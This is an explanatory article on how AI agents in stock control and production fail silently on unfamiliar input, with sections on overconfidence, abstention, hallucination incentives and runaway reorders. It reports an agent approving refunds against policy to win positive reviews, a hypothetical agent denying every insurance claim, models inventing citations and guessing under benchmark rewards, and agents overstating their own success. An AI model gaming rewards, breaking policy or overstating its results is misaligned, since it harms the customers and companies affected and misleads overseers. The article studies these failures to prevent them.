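# Silent failure of autonomous agents on unfamiliar input in live business operations

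## What silent failure means and where it occurs

A silent failure is a wrong action or result that triggers no error message, alarm or request for help. Ordinary software and machinery can also fail this way, but the problem has grown because companies now let artificial intelligence (AI) systems order stock, schedule production and update business records. Such a system eventually receives input unlike anything its builders trained or tested it on, and it may keep operating without slowing down. Staff then discover the failure from its consequences, such as a full warehouse or a loss in the quarterly accounts.

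The phrase "silent failure at scale" came into common use in March 2026 through an article by Barbara Booth for the American business broadcaster CNBC. Beam AI's *Silent Failure at Scale* dates the article to 1 March. The phrase came from Noe Ramos, vice president of AI operations at the software company Agiloft. According to Market Realist's *Expert warns AI’s biggest issue isn’t the mass layoffs* (2026), she told CNBC that small errors build up over weeks or months, and that people are slow to notice "because nothing crashes".

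One example in the CNBC article is about a beverage manufacturer. According to the Romanian television news service Știrile ProTV, which retells the example, the manufacturer's AI system did not recognise new holiday labels, treated them as an error signal and kept starting new production orders. The company ended up with several hundred thousand cans it did not need.

The evidence for this story is thin. CNBC's source was John Bruggeman, chief information security officer at CBTS, a technology firm that sells consulting on both AI and security and so gains when companies worry about either. His job includes advising other organisations, according to his SC Media contributor profile, *John Bruggeman*, so he could well have heard of the incident from a client, but nobody from the factory has spoken in public. Știrile ProTV and the short summary in Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* both depend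 on the CNBC article, so they count as one source, and neither gives a company name, date or loss figure. Neither reports the detection delay, which is the time from the first wrong action to when someone noticed. The can case can illustrate how a failure of this kind might run, but it can't be used to estimate how common such failures are or what they cost.

### The terms, applied to the cans

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as placing an order, rather than only giving advice. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) distinguishes agents, which need less supervision, from chatbots, which wait for a person's prompt. The published accounts do not specify what kind of AI the beverage maker used. It may have been a camera with an image classifier connected to scheduling software, or something built on a language model. Either way, the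 system was an agent if it could start a production run without a person's approval.

Out-of-distribution input differs in kind from the data a developer used to train or validate the system. Whether an input qualifies depends on that data and has little to do with how strange the input looks to a person. A dented can under bad lighting is in distribution if the training pictures included dents and bad lighting. A snowman on the label wouldn't confuse anyone in the factory, but it is out of distribution if the design came out after the training pictures were taken.

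The wider term is dataset shift, a change after deployment in the inputs a model receives or in what they imply. Statisticians write the situation as a joint distribution $p(x, y)$, where $x$ is the input (say, a picture of a can) and $y$ is the right answer (say, "sound" or "faulty"). The distribution factors in two ways:

$$p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

The kinds of shift differ in which factor moves.

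In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. The cans carry a new design that was absent from the model's training pictures, but the right answer for a picture of a sound can is still "sound".

When the frequencies change, $p(y)$ changes but $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same. Suppose a model identifies products from pictures, and festive cans made up one in a thousand of its training pictures. In December they make up half the cans on the line. Each festive can looks the same as it did in training, but because the model learned that they were rare, it will tend to classify a blurred one as a misprinted ordinary can.

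Statisticians call it concept shift when the meaning of an input changes, and with it $p(y \mid x)$. Until November, a can without the standard label was a mistake, and the factory had to replace it, but from the first festive run onwards such a can could be a product ready to ship.

The can case may involve more than one of these at once, depending on the component. Suppose a camera module inspects the labels and passes a fault code to a scheduler. (The accounts do not describe the system's build, so this is a guess at a common design.) The camera module receives a picture unlike its training data, but the scheduler receives a code it has processed many times before, and only the code's meaning has changed. A detector for unfamiliar input would therefore find nothing wrong at the scheduler, which starts the production runs.

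A loud failure stops the work or calls for attention. Older software that could not interpret a query would return an error or do nothing, according to SAN's *Is the AI hangover finally happening, or is something else going on?* Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* contrasts software, which usually fails by freezing or crashing, with agents, which increasingly fail by continuing down a path the user does not want. In the beverage plant, a loud failure would have stopped the line, displayed a message about an unknown label and brought a supervisor over to look. The plant would have lost some minutes of output.

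Silent failures also occur without AI. A spreadsheet with a wrong cell reference produces a wrong total without a warning, and factories had silent failures before they had AI. Plant Services' *Berentzen boosts bottling line efficiency with digital traceability and AI-driven production planning* describes a drinks maker whose quality data, before it modernised, often arrived so late that labelling errors could continue for extended periods. An agent also acts on a supposed fault. At Berentzen a fault persisted until someone caught it, while the system at the unnamed beverage maker also ordered more cans because of the supposed fault.

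The can case was a silent failure even though the system registered an error, because that error concerned the cans, which were fine. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the system warned anyone about its misreading or the growing number of runs, and the agent dealt with the supposed fault without asking anyone.

### From the forecast to the ledger

An agent's misreading of an input becomes a financial loss by passing through a series of ordinary business steps, each of which used to give someone a reason to check it.

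The series starts with a forecast of sales or a count of stock. University of Georgia's *What happens when production planning gets too big for spreadsheets* describes how production planning at Nonsuch, a small brewery, depended on one person's spreadsheet before the brewery turned to an AI tool. Businesses are also automating stock counts, with mixed results. Starbucks has withdrawn a tool that confused similar kinds of milk, according to Engadget's *Starbucks abandons its AI inventory tool after only nine months*.

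A replenishment rule then turns the number into a proposal. The rule usually adds the stock on hand to the stock already on order. If the sum falls below a set level, the rule proposes a quantity that would bring it back up to a target. It does not use information about why the sum is low, so a thousand cans missing from the count because a camera rejected them have the same effect as a thousand cans sold. This is the most likely way a label fault could have started new production, since cans the system classed as faulty would not have counted towards the order, though no published account confirms it.

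The proposal becomes a purchase order to a supplier or a production order to the plant, and the company commits materials and machine time. When the goods arrive, the warehouse books a goods receipt, which raises the recorded stock. If a supplier is involved, the accounts department compares its invoice with the purchase order and the goods receipt before paying, a check known as a three-way match. The match catches disagreements between documents. An order that nobody needed still passes, because the order, the receipt and the invoice all agree. Some companies also use agents to look for wrong charges. *A Mark Cuban–backed vegan cheese company trained AI to scrutinize cardboard boxes* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Rebel Cheese, a vegan cheese company in Texas, credits an agent with finding overcharges on its shipping boxes.

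The transaction then enters the ledger, the company's central record of accounts, where unsold cans count as an asset. At the period close, usually monthly or quarterly, accountants do a reconciliation, comparing two independent records of the same quantity, such as booked stock and counted stock. Surplus cans can pass this check too, because they are in the warehouse. The problem appears when someone asks whether the cans will sell. If they won't, the company takes a write-down, an entry that lowers the recorded value of the stock and reduces profit.

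| Step | Where a person used to look | Where an agent can now act |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast or stock count | A planner questioned odd figures; a clerk walked the shelves | Produces the forecast or counts from images |
| Replenishment rule | A buyer overruled proposals that made no sense | Accepts the proposal or changes the settings |
| Purchase or production order | A manager approved the order | Releases the order |
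| Goods receipt | Warehouse staff checked the delivery | Books the receipt from a scan |
| Invoice | A clerk compared the documents | Matches them and approves payment |
| Ledger | A bookkeeper chose the account | Posts the entry |
| Period close | An accountant chased differences and judged whether stock would sell | Reconciles the records and drafts adjustments |

The middle column includes a lot of checking that was never in any job description. A buyer who knew the holiday cans were coming would have discarded a strange proposal without recording it. TechTarget's *AI didn't break enterprise systems* mainly argues that supply chains used to work partly because people compensated for gaps, whereas a machine-learning model fed wrong data "does not slow down or hesitate". It relies on editorial experience and gives no measurements, but its description of the work is credible.

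It is harder to say how far companies have moved into the right-hand column. According to TechTarget, generative AI still produces recommendations and people make the final decision. *How Autonomous AI Agents Are Orchestrating Enterprise Workflows End-to-End*, a blog post from Ciklum, a vendor with a product to promote, says agents already run the whole sequence from invoice to payment, with a named owner for every exception and a reconciliation at the end. Both accounts can be true of different companies. The vendor limits its claim to bounded work with known tools and written policies, and warns that outside those limits "autonomous" soon comes to mean "unattended".

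Companies therefore have to choose where to keep a person involved. In an interview with the IEEE Computer Society, a practitioner named Debnath recommends a person in the loop for high-risk actions, a person on the loop (watching, with the power to step in) for autonomous processes that need monitoring, and nobody in the loop for low-risk tasks. According to Știrile ProTV, Ramos wants companies to shift from the first arrangement towards the second, so that staff watch trends and anomalies instead of checking every output. The can case is hard for any scheme that sorts actions one at a time, because a single production order for a product the company makes every week looks low-risk. The danger lay in the repetition, which a person approving each order separately could also have missed.

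### Three readings of the can case

People who agree on every published fact about the cans can still disagree about what went wrong. This matters because each diagnosis leads to a different purchase or rule.

One reading puts the fault in the model, though the reported facts fit this reading less well than they first appear to. On this view, the model had no working way to detect unfamiliar input. A classifier that offers only "sound label" and "faulty label" must put a snowman design into one of the two. The remedy would be to add a detector for unfamiliar input and a rule for abstention, meaning that the system declines to act or passes the decision to a person when in doubt. However, the system failed to recognise the festive can's label and treated that failure as an error, which is close to what a novelty detector does. If so, the detection worked well enough, and the fault lay in the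 response that someone had attached to it.

That suggests the problem lies in the instructions. Virtuwise quotes an unnamed expert as saying that these systems do "exactly what you told them to do, not just what you meant". If the instruction amounted to "replace every can that fails label inspection until the order is full", the system followed it. Schneier on Security gives similar hypothetical cases, including an AI agent that clears a backlog of insurance claims by denying them all. Its companion piece, *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026), proposes measuring the gap between what an agent does and what the person meant, so that buyers could compare agents. On this view, the remedy is to write the purpose and limits into the instruction (for example, no more than two replacement runs without a signature) and to test agents for literal-mindedness before they go live.

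Whoever wrote the instruction presumably did not have holiday labels in mind, and no one can list every exception in advance. A cap on runs is the better half of the remedy because it works even when no one has foreseen the exception. The explanation that the agent followed its instructions literally also fits another example from the CNBC article better. According to Știrile ProTV, IBM found a customer-service agent that had begun approving refunds against policy because approvals brought positive reviews. That agent was pursuing the wrong goal on familiar input.

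The remaining diagnosis has little to do with the AI. People at the company commissioned the holiday design, approved it and loaded the printed cans onto the line, so the company had the information that its system lacked, but it had no procedure for passing it on. Such procedures exist. At a distillery described in inVISION's *Brand Protection*, the quality manager or an operator adds "golden references", approved sample images, to the inspection system whenever bottles, labels or packaging change. The article presents the update as easy, as trade-press articles about products tend to, but the step itself is straightforward. Pandruju (2026) argues more generally in *AI Doesn’t Break Where You Think* that companies blame the model for failures that arise in the system around it. Mitchell Amador, chief executive of the security company Immunefi, adds in the CNBC article that many companies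 have never documented their processes, exceptions or limits, and that autonomy exposes the gap at once.

If that is right, the beverage maker needed a rule that no new label reaches the line until a named person has updated the inspection system. Such a rule would cost little and wouldn't require a better model, but it covers only the changes a company makes knowingly. For other changes, such as a smear on a camera lens or a supplier's unannounced switch to a shinier ink, the company still needs a system that can detect when its output is uncertain.

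Bruggeman advised having a kill switch that several people know how to find and use. This advice is consistent with all of these diagnoses, but it doesn't resolve the problems they identify, because a switch can shorten a bad run only after someone notices it. A single switch may also not be enough. Știrile ProTV notes that stopping an agent connected to financial platforms and internal workflows can mean blocking several processes at once.

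No one has published the documents needed to choose between the diagnoses. The system's log would show whether it classed the cans as faulty or unknown, its instructions would show what it was supposed to do in each case, and the plant's change records would show whether anyone had told the system's maintainers about the holiday labels.

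## Why a model can be confident about input it has never seen

Suppose the beverage maker's system classified the festive cans as faulty. It might log a confidence above 99% for each can, even if the developer had never trained it on a picture of a snowman. A classifier can produce such a number without malfunctioning, because of how it normally turns scores into probabilities.

### How a classifier divides its confidence

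A neural-network classifier first computes a score for each class it offers. For an input $x$ and $K$ classes, call the scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. They can be any numbers, positive or negative, so a last step called softmax converts them into probabilities:

$$P(\text{class } k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}}$$

The denominator is the sum of the numerators for all $K$ classes, so the probabilities always add up to one. An inspection model with the classes "sound" and "faulty" has to divide 100% between those two, leaving nothing for "new label". Adding a third class, "other", helps only as far as the developer can supply training pictures for it, and those can't include labels that don't exist yet.

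The model could still split the total evenly, which would indicate doubt, but the split depends entirely on the gap between the scores. With scores of 2 and 0, the first class gets $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 0.88. If both scores are multiplied by five, it gets 0.99995. The bigger scores favour the same class and need not come from better evidence about the can.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in a common type of network the scores drift apart in this way as the input moves away from the training data. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from such units cuts the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and inside any one region each score is a linear function of the input. Now take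 an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$. Since the number of regions is finite, the path must at some point enter a region that it never leaves. From there on every score changes at a constant rate, the gap between the top score and the others widens without limit, and softmax pushes the winning class towards certainty:

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \max_k P(\text{class } k \mid \alpha x) = 1$$

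The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical slopes within a region, a condition Hein and colleagues regard as very weak. It also requires that the input can grow without limit, which is more restrictive. Pixel brightness is bounded, so the theorem does not directly apply to photographs and proves nothing about the festive cans. The evidence for images is experimental. Hein and colleagues cite earlier reports of high confidence on meaningless images and in a medical diagnosis task. The theorem also does not cover the language models behind many current agents, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

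Weights, prices and order quantities have no such ceiling. If a supplier's file switches from kilograms to grams, every weight in it becomes a thousand times larger, which is the kind of change the theorem describes. Whether a factor of a thousand is enough to produce high confidence depends on the network. The theorem doesn't apply to a system that clips its inputs to a fixed range, but such a system may still be confident about unfamiliar input.

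Correcting the output after training does not solve the overconfidence. Developers often divide all the scores by a constant, called temperature scaling, but if the gap between scores grows without limit, it still does so after division. The network's design matters more. Hein and colleagues show that radial basis function networks, in which the scores fade with distance from the training examples, assign nearly equal probability to every class far from the data. They also trained ordinary networks to assign equal probabilities on noise images and on the nearby variations that produced the highest confidence they could find. This sharply lowered confidence on noise and unrelated pictures while leaving accuracy about the same. A simpler version that skipped the search for these variations still produced high confidence close to the noise images. Training can therefore reduce overconfidence,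 but someone has to choose which images represent unfamiliar input.

### When the system should ask a person

A company has to decide when its system's confidence figure is high enough to act on. C. K. Chow published the standard rule in 1970. In the general form in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), the system should decline to decide whenever the expected loss from deciding is at least as large as the loss from declining.

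Say a wrong production run costs 40,000 dollars, and a human check that would catch the mistake costs 50. If $p$ is the probability that the run is wrong, acting without a check costs $40{,}000 \times p$ on average, so the system should act alone only when

$$40{,}000 \times p < 50 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < 0.00125 = 0.125\%$$

The two sets of scores above fall on opposite sides of this threshold. The expected loss is about $4,800 at a confidence of 0.88 and about $2 at 0.99995, so a person reviews the first case, while the run starts in the second.

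Chow's rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold the probability is on, not its exact value, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. Even that is hard to establish when the threshold is one error in 800. To claim with the usual 95% confidence that the error rate is below that, the plant would have to check about 2,400 decisions and find no mistakes. The result would apply only to input of the same kind.

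The rule is unreliable on unfamiliar input because it uses the model's own estimate of $p$. Chow's derivation assumes complete knowledge of the probabilities, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of them "impossible in practice". According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are significantly wrong. A developer can correct the estimates on familiar input by comparing them with what happened, but there is no record to compare with for the first festive can. If the model puts the chance of error at 0.005% and the true chance is 90%, the rule approves a run with an expected loss of 36,000 dollars. Hein and colleagues likewise conclude that a reject option that relies on the classifier's output will not catch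 the inputs in their theorem.

### Can any detector guarantee a warning?

The plant could leave the classifier unchanged and add a separate detector for unfamiliar input. In a 2022 paper, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Zhen Fang and colleagues examined whether such a detector's performance can be guaranteed. In their set-up, the detector learns only from familiar examples and then receives a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, approaches the lowest error that its set of candidate rules allows, whatever the unfamiliar input is.

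Researchers have proved that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar input in every setting. One obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar input. If a smudged ordinary label and a new label can produce the same picture, the detector can't learn from familiar examples alone how to treat that picture. Even without overlap, detection can be difficult to learn. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that in one setting without overlap, detection is learnable only if the candidate rules include almost every possible function.

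These results rule out a guarantee that a detector will catch every kind of unfamiliar input, but a given detector may still work in a given factory, where the camera is fixed and the unfamiliar objects are mostly cans. Fang and colleagues also identify conditions under which detection is learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory "highly pessimistic", given that detection works reasonably well in practice. When they let the number of examples needed vary from case to case, instead of requiring one number that suffices for all, several of the negative results become positive. A buyer can still fairly conclude that a supplier who promises to catch anything unfamiliar is promising too much. How well particular detectors perform has to be tested by experiment, which a later section covers.

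### Why language models guess

An agent built on a language model also uses softmax, but over tokens (words and pieces of words), so unlike the can classifier, it can write "I do not recognise this label" or call a tool that alerts a supervisor. It often gives a confident answer instead, and a missing class can't explain why.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-stage explanation for a model's confidence about unfamiliar input, based on how developers train and grade models. The paper defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI when it appeared.

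In pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model will make errors even if that text contains none. Any model that can generate valid statements can also be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, and they show that its rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate in classifying them. Spelling errors are rare because spelling has patterns that a model can learn. Birthdays have no such patterns, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities match how often it is right, a form of calibration that pretraining tends to produce.

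Post-training then turns the model into an assistant and could in principle teach it to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore earns $p$ points on average, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is better than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine grade this way. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software, a task closer to an agent's work than answering quiz questions.

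Their remedy is to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and to state the threshold $t$ in the question. Answering then beats abstaining only when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t$$

This is Chow's rule applied to an exam. The production run above has a threshold of 99.875%, so a test written for that factory would deduct 799 points for each wrong run. The highest threshold Kalai and colleagues suggest is 90%, which carries a penalty of 9 points.

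The original paper offered little direct evidence that models ignore such penalties. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later article by the same team (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), provides some. They gave four leading models of 2025 a set of 4,326 factual questions and stated the scoring in the prompt. The models abstained more as the penalties rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. The team also tested a simple precaution in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also lowered the accuracy score, so a developer guided by the leaderboard would have dropped it. It raised the score when the prompt stated the penalties.

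Models are overconfident and have an incentive to be, but it is less certain that the incentive causes the overconfidence. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala describes the 2025 work as "entirely theoretical". Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, notes that the 2025 work does not separate a model's inability to retrieve a fact from its incentive to answer anyway. Naboulsi tried to separate them with 900 questions, some about well-known publications or court cases, some about obscure ones, and some with no correct citation. Among open models, post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. If reward were the cause, the rate should have risen most where the incentive to invent a source was strongest, but it did not. Obedience to a request for sources could explain the same figures, and Naboulsi's verdict on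 the incentive account is "possibly, but not proven".

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes between using a benchmark to choose among finished models and using it as a reward during training. Using it to choose affects only which models reach customers, while using it as a reward directly trains models to guess. Kalai and colleagues say that developers optimise for benchmark scores throughout, but do not measure how much.

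Changing the reward may also be harder than the algebra suggests. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) deals with training that penalises errors and offers abstention as a safe choice. If the model abstains on every attempt at a question, every attempt earns the same reward, so the training method has no difference to learn from. Other teams have reported this kind of "abstention trap", though some have also trained abstention successfully.

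Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the most serious limit of their theory for business agents. The theory treats an answer as right or wrong given the prompt, and it leaves out errors that depend on context the prompt does not contain. In the can case, the prompt did not mention that the company had ordered a holiday design, so a model could be perfectly calibrated on everything in its prompt and still start the run.

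### Whether confidence tracks errors over many steps

An agent usually takes many steps to complete a task. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the whole task succeeds about 61% of the time, so a useful confidence signal has to predict whether the whole task will succeed.

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, write the uncertainty $U$ of a run with $T$ turns as a sum, in which each term depends on what came before it:

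$$U(\text{run}) = U(\text{request}) + \sum_{i=1}^{T} \big[\, U(\text{action}_i) + U(\text{observation}_i) \,\big]$$

Methods designed for single answers usually measure only the uncertainty of the model's own output. The scheduler in the previous section received a familiar fault code from the camera module. Given that code, starting a new production run may have been an almost certain choice, but the uncertainty lay in whether the code still meant what it used to. Oh and colleagues also list practical obstacles: many vendors do not consistently provide token probabilities, sampling a long task several times to compare the results costs too much, and stated confidence tends to inflate as the record of the task grows.

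Researchers judge such signals by calibration and AUROC. In a calibrated signal, for example, tasks given an 80% chance of success succeed 80% of the time. AUROC is the chance that the signal ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A signal can do well on one measure and badly on the other. An agent that succeeds on 35% of tasks and reports "35%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone choose which tasks to check.

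*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models on 100 software repair tasks. For each model, one agent did the repair and a second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance that it had succeeded. After reading the finished repairs, the second agents gave average estimates of 73%, 77% and 61%, while the true success rates were 35%, 22% and 27% respectively. Two other papers look for better signals of success. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) compares token probabilities with the internal states of small open models, and *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) describes training a small model to state better estimates.

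| Test | Tasks | Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Simulated customer service | Token probability, token entropy or stated confidence | 0.47–0.69 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Software repair | Stated chance of success, before the work | 0.53–0.64 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Software repair | Stated chance of success, after the work | 0.51–0.58 |
| Mammen and colleagues | Shell commands, database queries, Python | Token probability | 0.45–0.70 |
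| Mammen and colleagues | The same | Internal states (better of two methods) | 0.70–0.84 |
| Hathidara | Household tasks in text, text games, simulated shopping | Stated confidence, before training | 0.46–0.58 |
| Hathidara | The same | Stated confidence, after training | 0.68–0.85 |

Without special training, an agent's stated confidence and its token probabilities often predict whether it is right little better than a coin toss. For all three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, a second agent's estimate was slightly more informative before it had seen the repair than after. The sample was small, so the margins of error are wide, and the differences are not statistically significant. They suspect that a plausible-looking result reassures the reviewing agent, which would matter to a company that uses one agent to approve another's purchase orders.

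A model's growing doubt during a task did not help predict failure either. As the work went on, one model lowered its estimate of success in 71% of cases and another in 97%, but by about the same amount whether the repair was going to succeed or fail. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs worked better. The share of failed repairs that it gave a 70% or higher chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. For one of the three models, however, the instruction only lowered all the estimates equally, which a simple statistical correction could have done more easily.

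The better-performing methods in the table work only under certain conditions. To read internal states, a company needs access to the model's inner workings, which vendors of closed models do not give, and a stock of past runs labeled as successes or failures. As a middle option, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, use token probabilities from the whole run instead of just the last step. Mammen and colleagues tested that method, and it scored 0.58 to 0.80.

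Hathidara's gains need careful reading because long episodes tend to fail. A predictor that used only the step number and output length scored between 0.79 and 0.86, as good as the trained confidence in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed that effect, trained confidence kept some predictive value (0.63 to 0.81), while untrained confidence fell to near chance. In further training on live household tasks, the model learned mainly to identify from the first step which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Before training, token probabilities predicted success better than stated confidence did. As a side effect of training, the model's token choices in the text games and shopping tasks became most certain on the steps of failing runs. A monitor that relied on token probabilities would have needed retesting after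 training.

None of these tests includes a model released after early 2026, and newer models may do better. A bigger limitation is that none of the tests was designed to measure confidence on unfamiliar input. Mammen and colleagues, for example, fitted and tested their methods on tasks from the same benchmarks. The table shows failure on hard but ordinary work, and there is little reason to expect the signals to improve when the input changes.

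### What counts as unfamiliar to a language model

Such a test would be difficult to design, because nobody outside the developer can say which inputs are out of distribution for a language model. A factory that trained its own classifier for cans can check the training pictures, but large language models are trained on trillions of words, and most developers do not publish that data. The data almost certainly don't include the factory's own fault codes, though they may well include a photograph of a snowman on a can.

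Researchers use proxies to estimate what a model has seen. Naboulsi wanted sources that existed but that the models had probably not memorised, so he chose works published before 2023 with at least 2 and fewer than 50 citations. This is a sensible proxy, but no business has citation counts for its labels and suppliers.

A workable substitute is the range of input on which the company has validated the agent. The company lists what it tested, such as label designs, product codes, suppliers, units, document formats and order sizes, and treats everything else as unfamiliar to the model, regardless of what was in its training data. An ordinary program can compare each input with the list before the agent acts, without using the agent's confidence. By this definition, the festive can was unfamiliar on the day the design arrived, even if the model's training data contained many snowmen.

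The substitute has drawbacks. A narrow list sends too many harmless inputs to people, at 50 dollars each in the example above. A broad list repeats the original problem, because two items that each passed testing can still cause an error together, as when a known supplier ships a known product in a pack size it has never used for that product. A list also misses concept shift, because a fault code whose meaning has changed stays on the list until someone who knows about the change removes it.

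## How one misreading becomes many orders, and why the accounts show it late

A misreading does little harm if the agent acts on it once. But stock control repeats the same calculation every day or hour, and each result depends on how earlier orders changed the stock. If the agent misreads an input the same way each time, it can place a long series of orders, each of them correct given the figures in the system.

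### Why the shortage never closes

The replenishment rule described earlier has a standard form, the order-up-to rule:

$$\text{order} = \text{target} - \text{stock on hand} - \text{stock on order}$$

Stock on order means goods the company has ordered but not yet received. With a target of 200,000 cans, 120,000 on hand and 40,000 on order, the rule orders another 40,000. If it left out stock on order, it would order 80,000, duplicating the 40,000 already on order.

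Replenishment systems were working from wrong stock counts long before anyone connected an AI agent to them. Shops usually calculate the stock figure in their database from incoming deliveries and scanned sales, according to *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems* (Kang and Gershwin, 2004). At one global retailer in the study, on average only 51% of a store's stock records matched the shelf exactly, and 76% came within five units.

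Kang and Gershwin focused mainly on theft, which lowers the stock but not the record. The system then reorders too late and the shelf runs empty, which customers notice. An unfamiliar label can cause the opposite error, where the record falls below the true stock. Rekik, Syntetos and Glock (2019) explain in *Modelling (and learning from) inventory inaccuracies in e-retailing/B2B contexts* that this leads to hidden inventory and unnecessary orders. Customers don't notice excess stock, so this error probably lasts longer.

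The size of the surplus depends on whether the counting error is a fixed amount, which Rekik and colleagues call additive, or a share of every delivery, which they call multiplicative. If a clerk overlooks a pallet of 1,000 cans, the error is additive. The rule orders 1,000 more, the new cans enter the record normally, and the surplus stays at 1,000.

If a camera misses a share of every delivery, it also misses a share of the replacements. The rule works while a replacement order is outstanding, because stock on order covers the gap. When the cans arrive, they no longer count as stock on order, but only some of them are counted as stock on hand. The gap reopens, and the rule orders again.

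### An invented can plant

In this invented example, a plant ships 40,000 cans a day, and the loading dock records every can that leaves. When a new label goes onto the line, the system that counts finished cans misses 60% of them. The plant can make replacements the same day.

The system counts only 40% of the cans the plant makes, so the plant has to make 100,000 each day to restore 40,000 to the record. The other 60,000 are surplus, which adds up to 300,000 cans in five days and 1.8 million in thirty.

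For any daily need $d$ and uncounted share $m$, the plant first makes $d$ cans and finds $md$ missing. It makes those again and finds $m^2d$ missing, and so on:

$$d + md + m^2d + \dots = \frac{d}{1-m}$$

Subtracting the $d$ cans that the plant needed leaves the surplus:

$$\text{surplus per day} = \frac{d}{1-m} - d = d \times \frac{m}{1-m}$$

The surplus factor $m/(1-m)$ rises slowly and then steeply as the miss rate $m$ increases. It is 0.11 when the system misses 10% of cans, 1 at 50%, 1.5 at 60% and 9 at 90%. If the system misses every can, the sum has no limit, and the plant keeps producing until it runs out of materials, machine time or floor space. A new label could cause this, since every can carries it. The several hundred thousand cans in the beverage case could have come from a total failure over a few days or a low miss rate over months.

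The surplus arises because the line and the dock count differently. If the dock also missed 60% of the cans, the record would fall by only 16,000 a day. The plant would then make 40,000 cans, the right number, to get 16,000 counted.

The loss is the rate of error multiplied by the detection delay. If $c$ is the loss on each surplus can and $T$ is the delay in days:

$$\text{loss} = c \times d \times \frac{m}{1-m} \times T$$

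Suppose a surplus can costs 30 cents in materials and energy, and the company later sells it for 20 cents, losing 10. The plant then loses 6,000 dollars a day, or 30,000 dollars in five days and 180,000 in thirty. A camera that missed 50% of cans instead of 60% would reduce the loss by a third, while noticing the problem after five days instead of thirty would reduce it by five-sixths with the same camera. The loss grows linearly only within limits, because a full warehouse stops production and cans that expire raise $c$.

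Lead time, the time between an order and its arrival, changes when the surplus becomes visible. Suppose cans take a week to arrive. Each day the rule replaces that day's shipments plus the uncounted part of that day's delivery:

$$\text{order today} = d + m \times \text{delivery today}$$

Orders rise to 64,000 a day in the first week, 78,400 in the second and 87,040 in the third, and keep rising toward 100,000. Deliveries in the first week are still 40,000 a day, because the plant ordered them before the label changed. The warehouse therefore looks normal for a week while orders run 60% too high. If someone stops the system at the end of that week, 168,000 surplus cans are already on their way.

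A false demand figure can have a similar effect. An article on Mondaq by the law firm Foley & Lardner describes a hypothetical agent that misreads duplicated demand data and orders too much, leaving the manufacturer with storage costs, write-downs and disputes over cancelled orders. The firm warns that standard contracts with AI vendors usually cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid, often one year's subscription. The cost of the surplus at the invented plant could exceed such a cap within weeks, and the company would bear the rest.

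The counting tool that Starbucks withdrew produced the kind of figure a replenishment rule uses. The app, supplied by NomadGo, counted items such as milk and syrups to track shortages, according to Fortune (2026).

### How the error reaches suppliers

The plant's surplus orders look like real demand to its suppliers, whose own forecasts can enlarge the surplus. Even without a misreading, orders tend to vary more than the sales behind them, and more at each step back towards the raw material, a pattern called the bullwhip effect. *The Bullwhip Effect*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, recounts that executives at Procter & Gamble coined the name after noticing that parents bought Pampers at a fairly steady rate, while shops' orders varied and the orders reaching the factory varied even more.

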